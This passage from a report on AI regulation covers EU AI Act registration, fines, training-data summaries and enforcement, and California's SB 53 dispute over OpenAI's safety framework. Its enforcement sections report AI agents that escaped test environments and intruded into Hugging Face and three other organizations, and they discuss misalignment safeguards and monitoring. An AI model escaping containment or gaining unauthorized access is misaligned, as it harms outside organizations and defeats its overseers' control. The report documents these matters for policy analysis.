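In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register exempted systems, though they would still have to document their assessment. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion of January 20, 2026. They argued that removing registration would weaken accountability and give providers an incentive to claim the exemption when they should not.

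The Council and the Parliament kept the duty to register. The European Union's final Regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but providers no longer have to summarize on the form why their system is exempt or list the member states where it is available. They must still describe the system's intended purpose and name the condition they rely on for the exemption.

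The company with the résumé table would therefore report that its tool organizes application data and performs a narrow procedural task. It would not have to explain publicly why it thinks inferring skills is not profiling. A researcher could find the claim but would have little evidence to test it without examining the product or persuading an authority to request the file. Authorities may also find it harder to pick out suspicious cases from thousands of short entries. The change saves each provider perhaps a paragraph of writing, since the provider must still prepare the full assessment.

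Registration also does not cover every kind of self-classification. A provider that decides its product is not an AI system, or that its purpose is not on the Annex III list, does not use the exemption and so registers nothing. Null compliance can therefore still arise. A company that wants to avoid attention has a reason to argue that its system was never on the list, even when the exemption would be the more natural argument. The guidelines on intended purpose and disclaimers may therefore matter more than those on the four conditions.

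### The price of a wrong classification

The AI Act's maximum fine of 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue applies only to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Article 99 of the Act sets lower limits for other violations:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue |
| Breach of a provider's duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
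| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For large companies the higher of the two amounts is the limit, while for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower. A company with €1 billion in revenue could pay up to €30 million for breaching the high-risk duties. A small company with €10 million in revenue could pay at most €300,000. This is less than the €400,000 that complying could cost for some systems, according to the estimates Yew and colleagues cite. At that cost, the maximum fine is smaller than the saving for any small company with revenue below about €13.3 million:

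€400,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ €13.3 million.

Bringing most systems into compliance would cost less than the fine. An authority that rejects a classification can also order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. For a company with one product, such an order is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

The Act also treats honest mistakes differently from deliberate evasion. If an authority thinks a provider has wrongly exempted a system, it can evaluate the system and require the provider to comply. Article 80 specifically prescribes a fine where the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements. Intent is hard to prove when the law is unclear, so a provider with a plausible written assessment has some protection even if the assessment is wrong. The rule is fair to confused companies, but it also gives companies a good reason to have lawyers document self-serving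 interpretations.

A company may also be able to avoid the question for years by selling its system early. If a system is on the market before the high-risk requirements apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Digital Omnibus, lawfully selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The résumé company could release its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the requirements. However, most AI software changes often, and the provider would have to decide after each update whether the change was significant. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers and banks could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely.

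## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but its rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Developers have had more than a year to interpret them, and some of their interpretations are public.

### What providers must do

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model for the authorities;
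- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who opt out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Outsiders can check the summary most easily, because providers must publish it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

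Providers of general-purpose models assess their own compliance, as do providers of most high-risk systems. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require corrections. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

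### Counting operations

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities and sets no numerical threshold. Two weeks before the duties began, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that a Commission spokesperson thought companies could assess this fairly easily.

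However, the number is only indicative. Freshfields explains that a model limited to transcribing speech can exceed it without being general-purpose, while a smaller but versatile model can meet the definition. The Commission's draft had set the figure at 10²², so fewer models are presumed to be covered under the final version.

The Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations used in training. A provider whose model reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. This check is stronger than the one on high-risk systems, where a provider can exempt its own product without waiting for approval, but it still relies on the provider's own count of operations.

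Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model, a token is a word or piece of a word, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on another 500 billion. Some of the training text came from a 30-billion-parameter model, which generated 100 billion tokens for this purpose. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the larger model isn't being trained.

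| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 6 × 2 billion × 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 2 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.6 × 10²² |
| Writing synthetic text | 2 × 30 billion × 0.1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²² |
| Total | | 10.8 × 10²² |

The compute for the main training run is 4 percent below the threshold of 10²³, but fine-tuning and synthetic data bring the total to 8 percent above it. The Act's recitals count both toward the systemic-risk threshold, and a careful company would count them here too, though an engineer could easily leave them out by mistake. Even without them, the company could not safely conclude that the Act does not cover its model, because the Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality.

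### Modified, open and older models

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, a third is 3.6 × 10²² operations, which would mean training it on about 3 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original developer used should apply a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold for other models is a third of 10²³, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most systemic-risk models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so a company that modifies one would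 rarely gain by claiming ignorance. A new provider's duties cover only its modification, unless it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, in which case it takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat a developer's own later changes as part of the same model's life cycle. A model released before August 2, 2025 does not need a training-data summary until August 2, 2027, while a newer one needs it on release, so a developer might describe a new release as a version of an old model to get the later deadline. In January 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

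Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. A model qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. These conditions fill part of the gap that Yew and colleagues identified in the Act's treatment of open-source licenses.

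### Five summaries in January 2026

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries that providers had published in the first months. They began with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. By January 2026 they had found no summary from any of the six.

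The researchers used an index of open-source models to find others. They found four labeled summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also graded a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not mention the legal duty.

To grade the documents, the researchers turned the template into 242 questions. An answer earned 1 point if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and important questions counted for more. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension made up the usefulness score.

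| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft responded to the template's question about whether it trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on user data.

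The researchers scored optional fields as if they were required, so a company could lose points without violating the rules. They also skipped questions that did not apply, which helped companies like Bria, which had less to disclose because it had used only licensed data. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, rather than both scoring it independently.

The six large developers had one reasonable excuse, which was that the AI Office published its template on July 24, 2025, only nine days before the duty began. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv the following January that they were working to understand the requirements. But by then small teams had completed the same form, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that three large companies had released new models without completing it.

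Blankvoort and colleagues suggest in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the companies were taking advantage of the year between the duty taking effect and the start of its enforcement. They present this as a presumption, and no internal documents confirm it. Their explanation fits the cost model from the first section, since the Commission could not yet impose a fine. The template left room to argue about detail, but it did not allow the provider of a new model to publish no summary.

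### What the large developers published later

The researchers' group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries on August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. New models and longer searching explain part of the increase. But all six large developers that had published nothing in January had at least one summary by December, which suggests that the prospect of fines mattered.

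The tracker grades 64 of the summaries. These are examples:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
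| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

No graded summary from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ on either measure. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled, although the template calls for web domains. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so a publisher could not tell whether its pages were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

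The Lab accuses most providers of ticking boxes to avoid real compliance, which would be symbolic compliance if true. But the Lab campaigns for more transparency, and its standard is stricter than the one the AI Office may apply. Open Future complains that the template accepts broad ranges where exact figures would be more useful. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the provider used particular works. A summary with a C may therefore be lawful. The missing web domains are harder to defend, because the template explicitly calls for them.

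The tracker also lists 46 models that, in the Lab's preliminary view, need a summary but have none. Google made 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. Anthropic's six run from Claude Opus 4.1 to the 4.6 models, but the company has published summaries for Opus 4.7 and later. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of these gaps may be legitimate. The Lab acknowledges that one summary could cover both Sol and Luna if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ much from it. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, three days after the duty began, as an upgrade to a model from that May. Its summary is overdue if Opus 4.1 is a new model, but not due until August 2027 if it is a version of the May model. Outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic classified it, so this is another case of null compliance.

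### What model owners write on Hugging Face

Small developers and individuals release far more models than these companies do. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face's repository cards, the pages where owners describe their models, datasets and applications, for repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after fines became possible. Of more than 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (about 0.03 percent) mentioned the AI Act.

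Two coders independently sorted the mentions and agreed on 95 percent of the cards they labeled. In 1,129 of the 1,394, the owner claimed to comply or said who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Many owners passed the responsibility to users. Few explained how they or anyone else had complied, so readers could rarely check the claims.

Nine cards stated that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training compute was below the Act's threshold of 10²³ operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's nonbinding guidelines, not the Act. The owner may still have been right about the model, but the argument treated a rough indicator as a guaranteed exemption. Other owners interpreted the rules less favorably to themselves, and one volunteered in its card that its system might be high-risk.

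The low number of mentions does not show how many owners comply with the Act, because an owner can comply without naming it on a card or can publish the documents elsewhere. Many repositories contain datasets, narrow models or small modifications that create no duties for a model provider. The researchers also excluded cards that were not in English. To estimate how many owners had broken the rules, they would first have had to identify which were providers of general-purpose models. They suspect that some owners rely on the open-source exemption, often without meeting its conditions. Even a valid exemption would not remove the duty to publish a training-data summary.

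The platform's users do little to fill this gap. Only 41 discussions mentioned the Act. Fifteen of those alleged a violation, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three. In another discussion, the owner of the image generator Stable Diffusion said it was retiring two old versions partly to prepare for the Act, so the rules have changed at least some conduct.

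### The Code of Practice as a signal

Large developers could present themselves as compliant more visibly by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security describe how providers can meet their duties. The safety and security chapter applies to systemic-risk models and requires a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and under the Act it must take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

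Companies gave these reasons for their decisions in July 2025:

| Company | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | Signed | To provide capable, accessible and secure AI to Europeans |
| Google | Signed | To give Europeans access to good AI tools, though it feared slower development and exposure of trade secrets |
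| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | It supports AI safety, but considered the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright rules excessive |
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. Meta and xAI have the same legal duties as other providers, but must show in another way that they meet them. Refusing to sign is not a violation, and Meta may sincerely believe that the Code exceeds the Act, even though that objection also serves its interests.

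Signing the Code made little visible difference to companies' training-data summaries. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Mistral or OpenAI, which had signed the whole Code, or from Meta or xAI, which had not. By December the grades for Meta's Muse Spark matched those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and the grades for Grok 4.5 matched those for Mistral Large 3. Open Future argues that it is harder for signatories to plead confusion because they had explicitly acknowledged the duty to publish a summary. The comparison covers only this duty, so it would not show whether signatories had better private documentation or stronger security than other companies.

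### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects providers to have checked the thresholds, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or complied in another way.

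More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"). Some had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

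These companies could no longer escape attention by publishing nothing, as companies often could under New York's hiring law. But the AI Office has limited capacity to check more than paperwork. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Even with full access to documents, the Office may have trouble deciding what counts as good enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly define what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when they can stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make developers disclose what they decided without requiring them to decide a particular way.

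A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the hardest question about scope so far. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report.

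Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing. The exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market, so the argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one the company already sells in the EU. An escaped agent can harm outsiders in either case. The companies may not share the lawyers' view. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, which suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply, or at least did not want to risk staying silent. By early December the Commission had apparently not ruled on the question or fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

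## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI disputes

The EU tells providers of general-purpose models what to document and publish, while California leaves more of the content to the companies. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a dispute over a clause OpenAI had written led a watchdog group to accuse the company of violating the law.

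### Who the law covers and what they must publish

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and other modifications count toward this total, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53's threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk. By the formula in the previous section, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach SB 53's threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

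A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act's civil penalties apply only to these companies, which have six main duties:

- Publish a framework that describes how they handle ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the measures they then take, and the risks of using models inside the company.
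- Follow that framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments and the results.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.
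- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

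Developers count their own training operations, and the Act creates no register of the companies it covers. Lawmakers seem to have noticed this problem, since they ordered California's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

The law's main novelty is the duty to follow the framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity, but now the state can sue. Lawmakers still left the content of the policy almost entirely to the company. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

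SB 53 is therefore only as strict as each company's wording. If a developer promises to halt work when a model reaches a certain threshold and then continues, it has clearly broken its promise. A promise to take "appropriate" measures gives the state much less to enforce, so a careful lawyer would have good reason to recommend the vaguer wording.

### The penalty and the good-faith exception

Only the California Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. New York City's hiring law counts each day of unlawful use separately, but SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. For the smallest company in the "large" category, one day's revenue is already more than the maximum for one violation:

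$500 million ÷ 365 days ≈ $1.37 million per day.

The maximum penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year. Anthropic was reportedly close to that annual rate in early 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies.

In the first section's cost model, F is therefore at most $1 million for a single violation. Even a company certain to lose in court would gain financially if its narrow reading saved more than that, and delaying a major model by a few weeks could easily cost more. But the state might find several violations in one release, and a company could lose customers if a court ruled that it had broken its own safety rules.

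The Act's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement can still violate the ban.

The exception covers statements, and the Act has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. A company that sincerely misread its own policy might therefore escape liability for announcing that it had complied but still be liable for failing to comply. Its good faith might persuade a court to treat the violation as less severe.

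Lawmakers added this exception late in the process to answer the bill's opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The limit on reportable incidents became important in July 2026.

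### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, giving its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Readers could have expected that policy to become Anthropic's framework under the new law.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new document to do so, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company reduces risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

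Anthropic said its new framework would be used to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company thought best practice should be. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (quoted in Wu, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, 2025). But SB 53's rules on changing a framework apply to the compliance framework, not the voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic released a new version of the voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which according to Gallagher dropped its central promise to pause development.

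Gallagher says Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy because it defines risk levels without binding the company to particular measures at each one. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic treated the law as an exercise in minimizing its commitments. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules. Anthropic presents the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

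OpenAI made a similar division on May 28, 2026, nearly five months after the Act took effect. OpenAI (2026) called its existing Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for specific legal obligations. In the second document, OpenAI identifies it as the company's framework under SB 53 and summarizes the safety framework the company needs as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice.

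Much of the technical content is the same in both documents. The cybersecurity thresholds, for example, use almost identical words. The consequences of reaching a threshold are different:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
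| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High": specific security measures and safeguards, including some against misalignment | "Tier 2": appropriate measures to keep the risk acceptable |
| A model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": the same general standard, with no specific duty to halt |

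The legal document also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, but its promises are less specific. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

There are reasonable explanations for keeping two documents. SB 53 and the EU Code use their own definitions, and OpenAI wants to revise its voluntary framework as the science changes. Companies might also make fewer ambitious promises if every one became enforceable. But the arrangement keeps OpenAI's most specific promises outside the document it must follow by law. A company could end up with the same two documents whether it wanted flexibility for good reasons or wanted to escape its commitments.

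SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policies, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If a company falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, the Attorney General might be able to sue, subject to the good-faith exception. The company could avoid this by openly admitting that it had not followed the policy.

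### The disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, before it had published the separate legal document. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

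A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that follow from that rating. For High cybersecurity capability, one is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model at large scale internally.

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive its developer or sabotage research to achieve them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model High and then released it without these safeguards. Because SB 53 now required OpenAI to follow its own framework, the group alleged that the company had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

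OpenAI had already answered in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack without a person directing it. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

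The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the Preparedness Framework, but in the column on risks. That column describes two dangers. Malicious people could carry out more cyberattacks, and a model with both cybersecurity skill and long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own controls, which would make every other risk harder to manage.

OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the text. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to match each safeguard to a risk, and safeguards against misalignment clearly belong with the second one. Another table in the framework lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as the suggested response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High in any area. This suggests OpenAI did have the combination of the two abilities in mind.

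Three other features of the text point the other way:

1. The disputed line contains a condition about large-scale internal use but none about autonomy. Whoever wrote it could have added a second condition just as easily.
2. If the other table already calls for a misalignment report for any High-rated model with long-range autonomy, the line on cybersecurity would add little under OpenAI's interpretation.
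3. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. A lack of autonomy would then be something for OpenAI to demonstrate in a safeguards report, not a reason to skip the report.

The Midas Project's interpretation is therefore more natural, although OpenAI's is not frivolous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

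### OpenAI judged the rule and the trigger

OpenAI had to be right both that the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy and that the model lacked that capability.

| Meaning of the clause | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A High rating is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| A High rating counts only with long-range autonomy | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

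OpenAI made both judgments itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The spokesperson told Nolan that this group was among the internal experts who had confirmed the finding on autonomy.

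That finding rested on weak tests. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and no fixed threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, particularly since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

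The system card itself contains some evidence for this objection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. Such persistence is part of long-range autonomy but does not prove it. Long-range autonomy would also require the model to carry out something as serious as a major attack without human direction.

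OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It assumed that the model had a dangerous cybersecurity ability because it could not rule one out, but assumed that the model lacked a dangerous ability in autonomy because it had no evidence of one. If OpenAI had taken the cautious approach in both cases, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the clause.

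OpenAI had been monitoring its models' internal use for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency toward misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the fact, so it could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

OpenAI's openness is the best evidence of its good faith. It voluntarily published the note about the ambiguous wording and the weaknesses of its tests, which a company trying to hide a violation would be unlikely to do. But it clarified the rule in the same document that introduced the first model the rule affected, and the clarification reduced its own burden. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

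Under SB 53, this openness would help OpenAI most if the state accused it of making a misleading statement about its compliance. It would help less if a court found that the framework required the safeguards, because good faith is no defense when a company fails to follow its own framework. A court might also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the one SB 53 required OpenAI to follow at the time. Nolan described its commitments as legally binding, and OpenAI's statements in that report do not dispute this.

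No court appears to have considered these questions. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the state had apparently taken no public action over the release. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May does not contain the disputed requirement, so the state would find it harder to bring the same case over a later model.

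### The dispute returns in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had reportedly worked without human direction for days, which seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had set in February. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*).

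Johnston's question was harder for OpenAI to answer than the original complaint because it was based on the company's own interpretation of the clause. But the intrusion does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved newer models, one of which was more capable than anything the company had released.

The intrusion also started an argument about the framework's highest level, Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, only as High, but several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

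A model can also qualify by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models in the Critical category, but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, since the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. When Nolan asked whether the models met the standard, OpenAI did not answer. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

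By late August, OpenAI had slowed work on its Astra model because of critical cybersecurity risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had also paused one type of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, kept its largest planned run of that training on hold, and begun rewriting its safety rules. The intrusion thus led to restrictions that the dispute over wording had not produced, although OpenAI still decided how extensive they were and how long they lasted.

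### What counts as a critical safety incident

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the unclear words were OpenAI's. The question of whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion depended on words that lawmakers had written. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
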